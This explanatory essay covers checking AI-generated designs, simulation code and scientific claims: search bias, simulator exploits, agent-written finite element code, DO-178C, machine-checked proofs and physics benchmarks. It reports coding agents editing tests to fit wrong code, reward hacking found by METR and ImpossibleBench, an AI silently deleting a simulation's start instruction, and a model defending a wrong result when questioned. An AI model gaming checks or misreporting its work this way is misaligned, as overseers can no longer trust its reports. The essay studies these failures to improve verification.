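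LEAP 71's first engine, which burned kerosene and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, fired for 3 seconds and then for 13. In December 2024 the company fired an aerospike with the same thrust, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. In the most recent reported tests, in late 2025, it fired two 20-kilonewton methane engines. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks. The engine with a conventional nozzle ran stably, with a combustion efficiency above 93 per cent. The other, an aerospike, reached its full pressure of 50 bar but fired only once because of trouble during start-up.

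The start-up problem shows that a steady burn is not enough evidence for the whole model. Pressure and temperature change quickly as an engine starts, and Josefine Lissner, LEAP 71's chief executive, notes that the density of methane depends heavily on both. Kayser told 3D ADEPT that from June 2025 the company tested a new engine every four weeks and that each one worked, which is true of the aerospike only if a single burn counts as working.

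The next engine is a much bigger step. Aspire Space (2026), the rocket company that will use it, announced in March that a Chinese manufacturer had printed an aerospike with 200 kilonewtons of thrust as a single piece in 289 hours. The company said that firings of two smaller aerospikes had validated the core design approach. But the new engine has ten times the thrust of the larger one, and it is made of Inconel 718, a nickel alloy that conducts heat far less well than the copper alloy used in the earlier two. Heat has to pass through the engine's wall into the coolant, or the wall melts, so the earlier firings provide only limited evidence about whether the new engine will survive.

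Aspire Space planned to fire the engine later in 2026. The test had not yet taken place on 12 October, when *Oryx, el cohete reutilizable de Aspire Space* (Marín, 2026) described the project.

### Why the winner of a search looks better than it is

Even an accurate and unbiased program becomes misleading when a search picks the best of many results. Suppose that every titanium bracket in a set has a true peak stress of 880 megapascals, which is above the yield limit of 860. The program's stress calculation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 megapascals. If an engineer analyses one of these brackets, the computed stress will be below 860 only 16 per cent of the time.

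A search analyses many of them and keeps the one with the lowest computed stress:

| Brackets analysed | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Computed stress of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 880 MPa |
| 10 | 1.5 | 849 MPa |
| 100 | 2.5 | 830 MPa |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 803 MPa |

On a bell curve, about one value in 160 lies more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the lowest of 100 values is usually near that point. About one in 20,000 lies more than 3.9 below, so the lowest of 10,000 is close to that. With 10,000 brackets, the winner seems to have a comfortable margin of 57 megapascals, but it is no better than the rest and would yield.

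The program's errors average zero across all the brackets. The bias comes entirely from choosing the bracket with the best score, and decision analysts call this bias the optimiser's curse.

In practice some designs really are better than others, and a search finds them too. Let s be the standard deviation of the designs' true stresses, e that of the program's errors, and m the number in the middle column of the table. If both follow bell curves and are independent, then on average

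real advantage of the winner = m × s² / √(s² + e²)
overestimate of the winner = m × e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose that 10,000 brackets have an average true stress of 880, and that s and e are both 20. The winner's computed stress is about 771, and its true stress about 826. It is likely to hold, but half of its apparent improvement is error. If the brackets are more alike, with s only 10, the winner's computed stress is about 794 and its true stress about 863, so it would probably yield.

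This makes the last stage of a search the least trustworthy. Early on, the candidates differ greatly, so a high score mostly means a better design. Later, the remaining candidates are nearly equally good, so their scores differ mainly because of errors.

The formulas simplify real searches in two ways. First, similar designs tend to have similar errors, so 10,000 variants of one bracket may behave like a few hundred independent ones, and the overestimate will be smaller than the formulas predict. Second, an optimiser uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, whereas the formulas assume random draws. If scores improve in some direction because the error is growing, the search will keep going in that direction, and the overestimate can be far larger than 3.9 standard deviations.

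### Faults that a search will find

Simulators have specific faults as well as random scatter, and the faults are the more serious problem. A long search may end at a design that scores well only because of one of these faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects such cases from dozens of researchers.

In one of them, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to brake aircraft that catch a cable as they land on a short runway. The programs had to keep the forces on the aircraft and pilot low. Some got perfect scores by applying a force so large that the computer couldn't store it and recorded it as zero. Recording it as zero was a coding mistake, but few people who verify code would think to test a force that no sensible controller would apply.

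Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam in simulated water. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which made the errors in each time step add up to free energy and let them swim at impossible speeds. The program was correct, but its time steps were too coarse for such rapid movements. Solution verification on an ordinary creature would not have revealed the problem, because the error became large only for the creatures that the search favoured.

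A third team's search for lens designs produced a system with excellent optical properties that included a lens 20 metres thick. The simulator probably calculated correctly how the lens would bend light, but nobody had set a limit on lens thickness.

These anecdotes do not show how often such failures happen, because researchers are more likely to remember a funny failure than an ordinary success. But they show that the faults can be in the code, the numerical solution or the specification. The checkerboards that optimisers produce in metal parts are another example of such a fault. Coding agents that pass their tests without doing the task have a similar problem.

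Ryan McClelland of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center sees milder versions in practice. His software takes a list of loads and connection points and generates dozens of designs for a spacecraft part within hours. He told Fast Company Middle East that some have features that are too thin or otherwise impractical, so an engineer still has to inspect them. McClelland can spot a flimsy strut by eye, whereas nobody can tell that one of the Princeton patterns will not work just by looking at it.

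Learned substitutes for simulation make this worse, because a search tends to end at unusual designs, where such substitutes are least reliable. *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) uses a neural network as a substitute when designing antennas that send and receive on the same frequency at the same time. The network predicts the antenna's behaviour from 5 to 8 gigahertz, while a genetic algorithm searches for good pixel patterns. The designers considered only symmetric patterns, which greatly reduces the number of candidates.

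An antenna like this must let very little of its own transmission leak into its receiver, so the search has to find patterns for which the network predicts a leak close to zero. If the predicted leak has an amplitude of 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of the power, and the network is typically wrong by 0.01, the true amplitude could easily be 0.02, which means four times as much leaked power. The same error would be tiny for a strong signal. The average error over all patterns, which developers often report, is therefore a poor guide to the error for the few patterns that the search selects.

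Machine-learning researchers have tried to correct for this during training. In *Conservative Objective Models* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues train the network to give lower scores to designs unlike those it has seen, which steers the search away from them. The search is then less likely to pick a bad design that the network overrates, but also less likely to find a good one that is truly new.

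### Checking a winner

The simplest remedy is to analyse the winner again with a second solver that had no part in the search. In the example with 10,000 equally bad brackets, the first solver calculates a stress of 803 megapascals for the winner, but the true stress is 880. If the second solver is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, its results will average 880 and it will reject the bracket 84 per cent of the time.

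A second program is a weaker check when its errors share causes with the first one's. Both may use the same material data, the same mesh or the same assumption about the bolts. If such shared causes account for half of the variance of their errors, the second program will on average repeat half of the first one's mistake and give about 841 megapascals. The bad bracket will then pass about 85 per cent of the time. The Princeton group's full simulation can catch errors in the neural network, but finding errors in the simulator itself requires a measurement.

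The second score must also stay out of the search. If the engineer rejects the first winner and keeps trying others until one passes, the second program becomes part of the selection. With 20 finalists that are all truly at 880 megapascals, the chance that at least one passes an independent second check is 97 per cent. Reactor analysts may be tempted to do the same by running another 59 simulations when they dislike the first result. An AI agent that revises its bracket until the numbers pass is also searching, so the people who judge its work need to know how many attempts it made and should keep some checks hidden from it.

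Another approach is to score each design under slightly different conditions. For a bracket, the program could vary the wall thickness and load direction, and count only the worst result. This rules out designs that depend on one exact dimension. Thompson similarly proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped the search would then find circuits that worked on any chip of that type. Since the chips could be tested in parallel, this would not have slowed the search down. But he admitted that it might fail, because no set of tests covers every combination of conditions.

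Simulated variation, like any sampling, does not reveal errors in the equations. It also covers only the variations the designers think of. Bird and Layzell could have required their oscillators to work in several rooms, but only if they had realised that a circuit might pick up radio signals.

A physical test of the final design is the best protection against errors in the software. A bracket with a true stress of 880 megapascals will bend permanently under the test load, whatever the software computed. The aerospike's start-up trouble appeared as soon as LEAP 71 fired the engine. But a test is a much better check under conditions that had no influence on the design. Thompson's circuit passed thousands of physical tests during the search, and its weaknesses appeared only when he warmed the chip with a light bulb, cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, and moved the circuit to another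 corner of the chip.

For the same reason, a team that repeatedly tests a single winning design and changes it after each failure is slowly fitting the design to the test. Engineers have always developed rocket engines this way, and it works well when each failure leads them to a cause they can fix, but less well when they only keep trying until something passes.

### Students with four weeks to build a jet engine

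In early 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried out AI assistants in the JARVIS Challenge, which gave teams of undergraduates four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering tool (MIT News, *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 2026). Staff were there to ensure safety but gave the students little guidance on the design.

Before a team could run an engine, it had to show that its design was safe by building and testing a smaller version of the combustor, the part where the fuel burns. Aircraft makers apply the same logic in their pyramid of tests. A team of five called 811 Crew won the contest by running its engine successfully.

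Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up the engineering of safety-critical hardware, but that engineering judgement made the decisive difference between teams. The students had to know when to trust the AI and when to challenge it. Since every team used AI, the contest could not measure how much time it saved. A successful run shows much less than certification would require, because a passenger aircraft engine has to survive bird strikes, ice and thousands of hours of use.

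Spakovszky also found that manufacturing, not design or analysis, limited the teams' speed. If this is true elsewhere, AI will increase the number of designs much faster than the number of physical tests. A team that once compared ten candidates on a computer before building one may soon compare 10,000. By the same calculation as for the brackets, the computed score of the design it builds will then be a much poorer guide to how well that design works.

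## Can AI-written code be accepted on the strength of its checks?

An engineer can calculate the stress in an AI-designed bracket with a finite element program that thousands of people have used. If the AI also writes the program, nobody else has run it, so someone has to check whether its results are right. AI agents usually test their own code before they hand it over, but the value of a passed test depends on who wrote the test and what it leaves out.

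### Seventeen finite element tasks

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 AI models to write code for 17 finite element tasks, such as the bending of a thin plate and the vibration of a solid block. Each model tried each task five times. An attempt counted as correct only if its results matched those of a reference program on every test input.

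When the models had to write the code in one go, without running it, their success rates ranged from 32.9 to 87.1 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest. Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code and revise it. In the simpler of two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5 per cent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1 per cent chance of getting all three right.

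These two measures can differ even more on a single task. Suppose a model succeeds in three attempts out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of those attempts, and all ten include at least one success, because only two attempts failed. Only one pick consists entirely of successes. The model scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 10 per cent on the second. The higher score is useful only to someone who can tell which program is right, and a wrong finite element program often runs smoothly and produces plausible results.

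The agents often could not tell. In 249 runs an agent finished its work and submitted a wrong program. Hamdi and colleagues examined how the agents had checked these programs:

| Problem with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant shapes, loads or results | 73.1% | Tested only a perfect cube; the program failed on a distorted mesh |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | Took a symmetric stiffness matrix as evidence that the whole method was right |
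| Shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Misread a material constant in the same way in both |
| Changed the test, or the reading of its result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the wrong output |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | Made permanent strain add up to a negative amount |
| Allowed too large an error | 4.4% | Set a tolerance bigger than the movement itself, so a result of zero would pass |

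Many runs had more than one problem. The shares are approximate because AI judges assigned the labels and initially disagreed about 145 of the runs.

Engineers know the two most common problems well. A stiffness matrix can be symmetric, and bolt forces can add up to the load, even when the rest of the calculation is wrong. Hamdi and colleagues want to add checks that would catch more mistakes, such as refining the mesh to see whether the error shrinks.

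Errors shared by the code and its tests are harder to find. An agent that misreads a material constant can write code and a hundred tests that use the same wrong value, and every test may pass. The expected answers have to come from a source other than the agent.

Hamdi and colleagues therefore gave the coding and the testing to different models. The tester received the task description and a compiled copy of the program, but not its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve the final program.

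In one run, the coder's first version matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. That solution was an even stretch, which is too easy a test, like Roy's fluid between two plates. Under other loads and on other meshes, the first version failed 7 of the tester's 15 tests. After the first correction, the tester shifted the whole boundary of the part by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it but did not, because one derivative in the code was wrong. The third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

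With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of three correct programs in a row was 88.8 per cent, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7 per cent. The best single agent, which used a different model, reached 78.8 per cent. Neither model in the pair had worked alone as an agent, so the gain may come partly from better models, or simply from being able to run the code. Hamdi and colleagues call the result exploratory and want a comparison with equal computing budgets.

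### Converged, plausible and wrong

A researcher simulating something new has no reference program like those in the finite element tasks. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube at low pressure and leaves carbon on a piece of copper foil. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, it never converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, each with a numerical criterion set in advance.

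Chiang and He use "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks right but contains the wrong physics. In one case, both assistants left the gas density out of an equation:

correct: methane carried = density × velocity × methane share
wrong: methane carried = velocity × methane share

As the gas heats from 300 to 1,273 kelvin, it expands about fourfold and speeds up. The program left out the density, so it did not account for the gas also getting thinner, and methane disappeared from the calculation around the copper, exactly where a real reaction would consume it. One attempt to remove the error made the methane fall to about 27 per cent of its inlet value.

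The check is to switch off the reaction, so that nothing consumes methane, and compare the methane share at the two ends of the tube. If it differs by more than 0.01 per cent, the equations are wrong, even if the picture looks plausible.

In the other false summit, the simulated copper was 98.5 per cent covered with carbon after half a second. The simulation had converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100 per cent, and mass balanced almost to the computer's rounding error. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude Opus 4.6 defended it by comparing how fast the reaction was with the flow of gas. Questioned again, it gave a more elaborate version of the argument, and the third time it gave a different argument for the same conclusion. The researcher found the mistakes, including an upside-down density formula, only by checking the simulation's equations by hand.

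A rough calculation would have shown that something was wrong. The copper has room for about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre, and at the estimated reaction rate about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles arrive each second:

filling time ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 90 seconds

This is almost 200 times as long as the simulation took. Chiang and He recommend rejecting any result that is more than ten times too fast, whatever explanation the AI gives.

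They call the second class of failure "silent drift", in which a wrong number enters at an early stage and stays there. GPT-5.4 set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second. The correct speed is 3.45 metres per second, which is the volume of gas entering each second divided by the cross-sectional area of the tube. The mistake survived 13 further prompts because the criterion for that stage required the gas in the middle of the tube to move twice as fast as at the inlet, and doubling the wrong speed also satisfies that.

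That criterion had another weakness, which shows that the criteria need checking too. Its factor of two is right for a round tube, but the final two-dimensional model represents flow between flat plates, for which theory gives 1.5.

This was one researcher working on one problem with models from the first half of 2026, so it does not show how often such failures happen. But the methane test and the filling time work as checks whichever model wrote the code, because the researcher can calculate the right answer without the AI.

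### Thirty factory models that ran

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) measured how many errors such checks catch. Two Claude models made 243 attempts to build factory simulations, ranging from a single machine to whole production lines. The researchers compared each result with a reference model and found that 207 simulations were right, 6 attempts produced no simulation, and 30 simulations ran but gave wrong answers. Checking that each simulation built and ran without jamming caught none of those 30.

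The researchers then wrote eight checks of how a model behaves. One uses Little's law, which relates the average number of parts in a factory to how often they arrive and how long they stay:

average number of parts = arrivals per hour × average hours in the factory

In one check, if ten parts arrive each hour and each stays for half an hour, there should be five in the factory on average. Another detects workers who are busy while their machine is stopped. Together the eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 correct ones.

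The checks caught 16 of 30 models, which overstates what they can do. Fifteen of the 16 had the same mistake, counting a worker's break as working time, and the sixteenth was flagged by accident. The researchers also already knew about the failures when they wrote the checks. When they planted 45 faults in correct models, the eight checks caught 11, while comparison with a reference model caught 32.

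None of the eight checks caught a misread task. In one task, demand had doubled according to the description, and the supplied factory model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled demand again, so the resulting models were consistent but simulated a factory with twice the correct demand.

Comparing a model with an independent one can also reveal mistakes by people. An agent rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop three times in ordinary code, and all three versions came out about 6 per cent slower than the original. The researchers checked the original model stage by stage and found that it kept the wrong crane busy. After they corrected it, nine new models built by agents agreed with it to within 0.4 per cent.

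### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, used AI to prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. In one case the AI got rid of some warnings by rewriting an input file, but the rewrite also removed the instruction that started the calculation, so the program finished without simulating anything. Taverniers and colleagues now allow only small local repairs and check that the requested calculation is still there.

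In the finite element study, agents changed a test or its interpretation to fit their code in 30 of the 249 failed runs. That is about 3 per cent of all 1,020 agent runs, but the true share may be higher because Hamdi and colleagues did not examine the successful runs.

Other studies have found much higher rates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR noted that the behaviour was far more common where the model could see the whole scoring program.

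*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. GPT-5 passed the tests in 76 per cent of its attempts at one version of the tasks. When the researchers hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old and tasks chosen so that cheating was possible or easy to recognise, so their rates do not apply to everyday programming. But they do show that a pass is weak evidence that a program does what it is meant to do if the agent could see or edit the test.

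### How airliner software is checked

Aircraft makers have always required more of flight software than passing its tests. They usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that aviation regulators accept. It sorts software by the harm its failure could do. Software at the highest level, A, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26.

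The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write down what the software must do, then refine this into requirements detailed enough to program from.
2. Programmers write the code and link each part of it to the requirement it meets. Reviewers question any code without such a link.
3. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not from the code.
4. They run these tests and measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised.

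If some code never ran, the engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The measure of coverage gets stricter with the risk. Suppose that a program may reverse an engine's thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the left or the right lever. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and one test can reach the statement that reverses the thrust. At level B, the whole condition must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself, which takes four tests:

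| On the ground | Left lever | Right lever | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the first input, so the result changed because the aircraft was off the ground. In the same way, the first and third rows show the effect of the left lever, and the last two show the effect of the right.

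Several of the agents' failures would have been easier to catch here. If an agent misreads a material constant, its error does not carry over into the expected results when another engineer writes the tests. An untested late change would also leave a gap in the record that links each version of the code to its tests.

This process doesn't require a human to have written the code. But a company that wants to skip the usual checks on the output of a tool that writes or checks code has to qualify the tool, which means showing that the tool reliably meets its own requirements. That would be extremely difficult for a language model, so in practice AI-written flight code would have to go through all the checks. The AI would save time on programming but much less on assurance, which often takes most of the effort.

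The standard does little to guard against a bad requirement. Boeing designed the 737 MAX's flight control software to act on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, the sensor it was using gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software could have passed tests written from that design, even with complete coverage.

### Programs that fail together

Independent review takes many hours of skilled work. Having several copies of an AI write the same program and accepting the answer most of them give would cost less, and it would work well if the copies' mistakes were independent.

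John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million more inputs.

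The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected. The programmers had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem hard, and some made the same mistakes in the geometry.

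Copies of one AI model have even more in common than students who took similar courses, because the copies share all their training. In the finite element study, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1 per cent of single attempts. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, three attempts in a row would all have succeeded 66 per cent of the time (0.871³). The actual figure was higher, at 79.4 per cent, because the failures were concentrated on a few tasks. On those tasks, another attempt will probably produce another wrong program.

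Using models from different companies helps, though they also share weaknesses. One task asked for the formulas that describe how a certain triangular plate element bends, and the 15 models solved it in only 4 of 75 attempts. Wrong programs tend to disagree on such a task, which warns the user. But two different models misread the problem about the factory whose demand had doubled in the same way in all nine attempts, so a vote would have been unanimous and given no warning.

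Extra copies are therefore a reasonable way to catch slips, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten unit, but a check based on different information is much better for catching misunderstandings. For example, hand calculations of the filling time did not depend on the simulation's code. The welding models could expose the expert's mistake because the agents had worked from a written specification instead of copying the expert's program.

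### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can cover every input to a program, while a test covers only one at a time, and a supplement to DO-178C already lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some tests. Checking a proof by machine involves a specification of what the program must do, the program itself, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker, which is another program that checks each step of the proof.

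Take a program that sorts a list of numbers by putting them one at a time into a new list. To prove that the new list is always in order, one can argue as follows:

1. A list with one number is in order.
2. If a list is in order and the next number goes just before the first larger one, or at the end if there is none, the list is still in order.
3. So the list is in order after every step, however many numbers there are.

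In a formal language each of these lines becomes many smaller ones, and the checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, no matter who wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that nonsense in an AI's proof does no harm, because the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again.

A bad design or program may pass most other checks by luck after enough attempts, but proof checking avoids this problem. If the checker works correctly, a proof it accepts is valid whether it was found on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth.

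Acceptance then depends on the checker. Most checkers are small enough for experts to study closely, but they can have bugs, and an AI that makes many attempts may find one. *Keel* (2026) describes a new checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers fed 64 million altered proofs to it and to an existing checker. The new checker, which had been proved sound, never crashed. The test exposed five bugs in the existing checker, including two that no other method had found.

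The specification needs at least as much care. Suppose someone specifies the sorting program like this:

each number in the output is no larger than the next one

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

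Adding that the same values must appear in the input and the output is not enough. Given 3, 1, 2, 1, a program could return 1, 2, 3 and drop the second 1. The specification has to include a count:

each value appears as many times in the output as in the input

Now only correctly sorted lists pass. But the specification still doesn't limit the running time. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would meet the specification, but it would be useless because sorting just 20 different numbers could take more than two billion billion attempts.

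### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently such proofs took so long that people wrote them only for a few important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a small test program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't try every input, since even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values. Claude proved that the test programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input up to a limit.

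EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Each program does one thing at a time, within a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

A Russian-language article, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq, a widely used proof checker, has checked them. The article also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which is a large practical benefit regardless of the proofs' value.

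People have to examine the model of the processor, because a proof about an inaccurate model may not hold on a real one. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel. They needed about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard model of the processor, which would otherwise have remained among the proof's assumptions.

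The Anthropic proofs and the xv6 proof both concern the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into those instructions and may have bugs. RISC-V processors are simpler to model than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, has since reported a similar proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux.

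### Choosing what to prove

A sorting library that always returned an empty list would never crash, so it could pass a proof like those for the 123 libraries. Logic errors like this are common, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for.

Ruling them out requires a specification of what the program is for. Sometimes one already exists. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows the published standard for its format. For most software, nobody has written anything so precise. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

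In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved instead. Pellettiere and Moorcroft give the same advice to engineers who claim to have a validated model. The advice matters more now that an AI can produce a specification and a proof overnight. The people who used to write such proofs spent years on each one, and other experts reviewed their specifications. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof may choose a property that is easy to prove.

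A specification is at least short enough to read. The one for sorting takes two lines, and a person can test it by planting faults in the program. If the proof still succeeds when the program returns an empty list or drops a duplicate, the specification is too weak. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested their checks the same way, by putting 45 faults into correct factory models.

Even a complete specification of engineering software covers only verification. A proof could show that a program solves its flow equations to within a stated error, but not that those equations describe the airflow after a wing has stalled. Proving that the strength calculations for Sleipner A followed the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 would not have helped either, because the formula in the code was wrong.

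## Can AI-generated scientific claims be checked in the same way?

Proofs can settle claims about programs, but many scientific claims are about the physical world. AI systems now help people produce such claims faster than anyone can examine them. Some claims come with evidence that anyone can test in minutes. Checking others requires redoing a long calculation or running an experiment, and sometimes the only check available is expert judgement.

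### Hard to find, easy to check

On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge said that the question came from Akhil Mathew and that work by the AI system Claude Fable had led to the answer.

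The conjecture is about rules that turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a rule's derivatives, is zero at any point where the rule squashes the surrounding space flat. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture was that two points would then end up in different places however far apart they were.

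The counterexample turns x, y and z into three new numbers. With w = 1 + xy, they are

first = w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy)
second = y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, w is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes longer to confirm by hand but is trivial for an algebra program. Together these facts refute the conjecture.

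Finding the rule was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts 1,299 equations that must hold for the determinant of a rule like this to be constant. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a rule.

Checking the counterexample doesn't require trusting the AI or knowing how many failed attempts came before it. Ramos and colleagues dated their machine-checked proof the same day as the announcement, and Tao's explanation came a day later. Three points share one result because a cubic polynomial such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, and each pair multiplies to the same cubic. Tao still lacked a fully satisfying geometric reason for one step of the construction, but the counterexample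 is correct without it.

Few scientific claims come with a certificate like this. The conjecture remains open for rules with two numbers, and if it is true for them, no single example can show it. A list of numbers also couldn't show that a drug works.

### When the answer key is wrong

Other claims are results of long calculations, and checking them means redoing the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, such as finding the width of the first disturbances in a flow over a flat plate. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and the AI agents did not see it, just as analysts in a good validation experiment do not see the measurements.

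OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right for $116 in total, or about $2.33 per problem. No other agent solved the one problem it missed either, and that problem's intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question. Each agent ran only once, so a repeat might give a slightly different score.

Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. They also found that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they widened the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

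Errors in an answer key become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 problems out of 100. If a weak model gets half the problems wrong, its answers will differ from the key on about 52, and the key will be wrong on only 4 of those. A strong model that gets 2 wrong will differ from the key on about 6, including the 4 where the key is wrong. Engineers allow for errors in their reference data by including measurement uncertainty in their comparisons, but benchmark scores usually include no such allowance.

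Reviewing only the disagreements also misses mistakes that the specialist and the agent shared, because their answers agreed and nobody had a reason to look again. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

A correct number can also come from a faulty argument, which is the premise of *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions, so that a memorised formula may no longer apply. Two of the weaker agents in Chandra and colleagues' test failed by applying a paper's formulas for a five-dimensional space to a four-dimensional problem. Engineers made a similar mistake when they applied Crater to a piece of foam far larger than any it had been tested on.

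### Did the robots make new materials?

Checking a claim about a material usually requires an experiment. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google DeepMind described the A-Lab, where robots carry out experiments that machine-learning tools plan and interpret. Chemistry World reports that the team claimed to have made 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts, a 71 per cent success rate, after 17 days of independent operation.

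The claim was that the robots had made the intended compounds and that nobody had made them before. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to identify each product. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the pattern expected for the intended compound. But different crystals can give nearly the same pattern, so a good match does not always identify the compound. For example, two metals may occupy separate positions in one crystal and be mixed at random across those positions in another.

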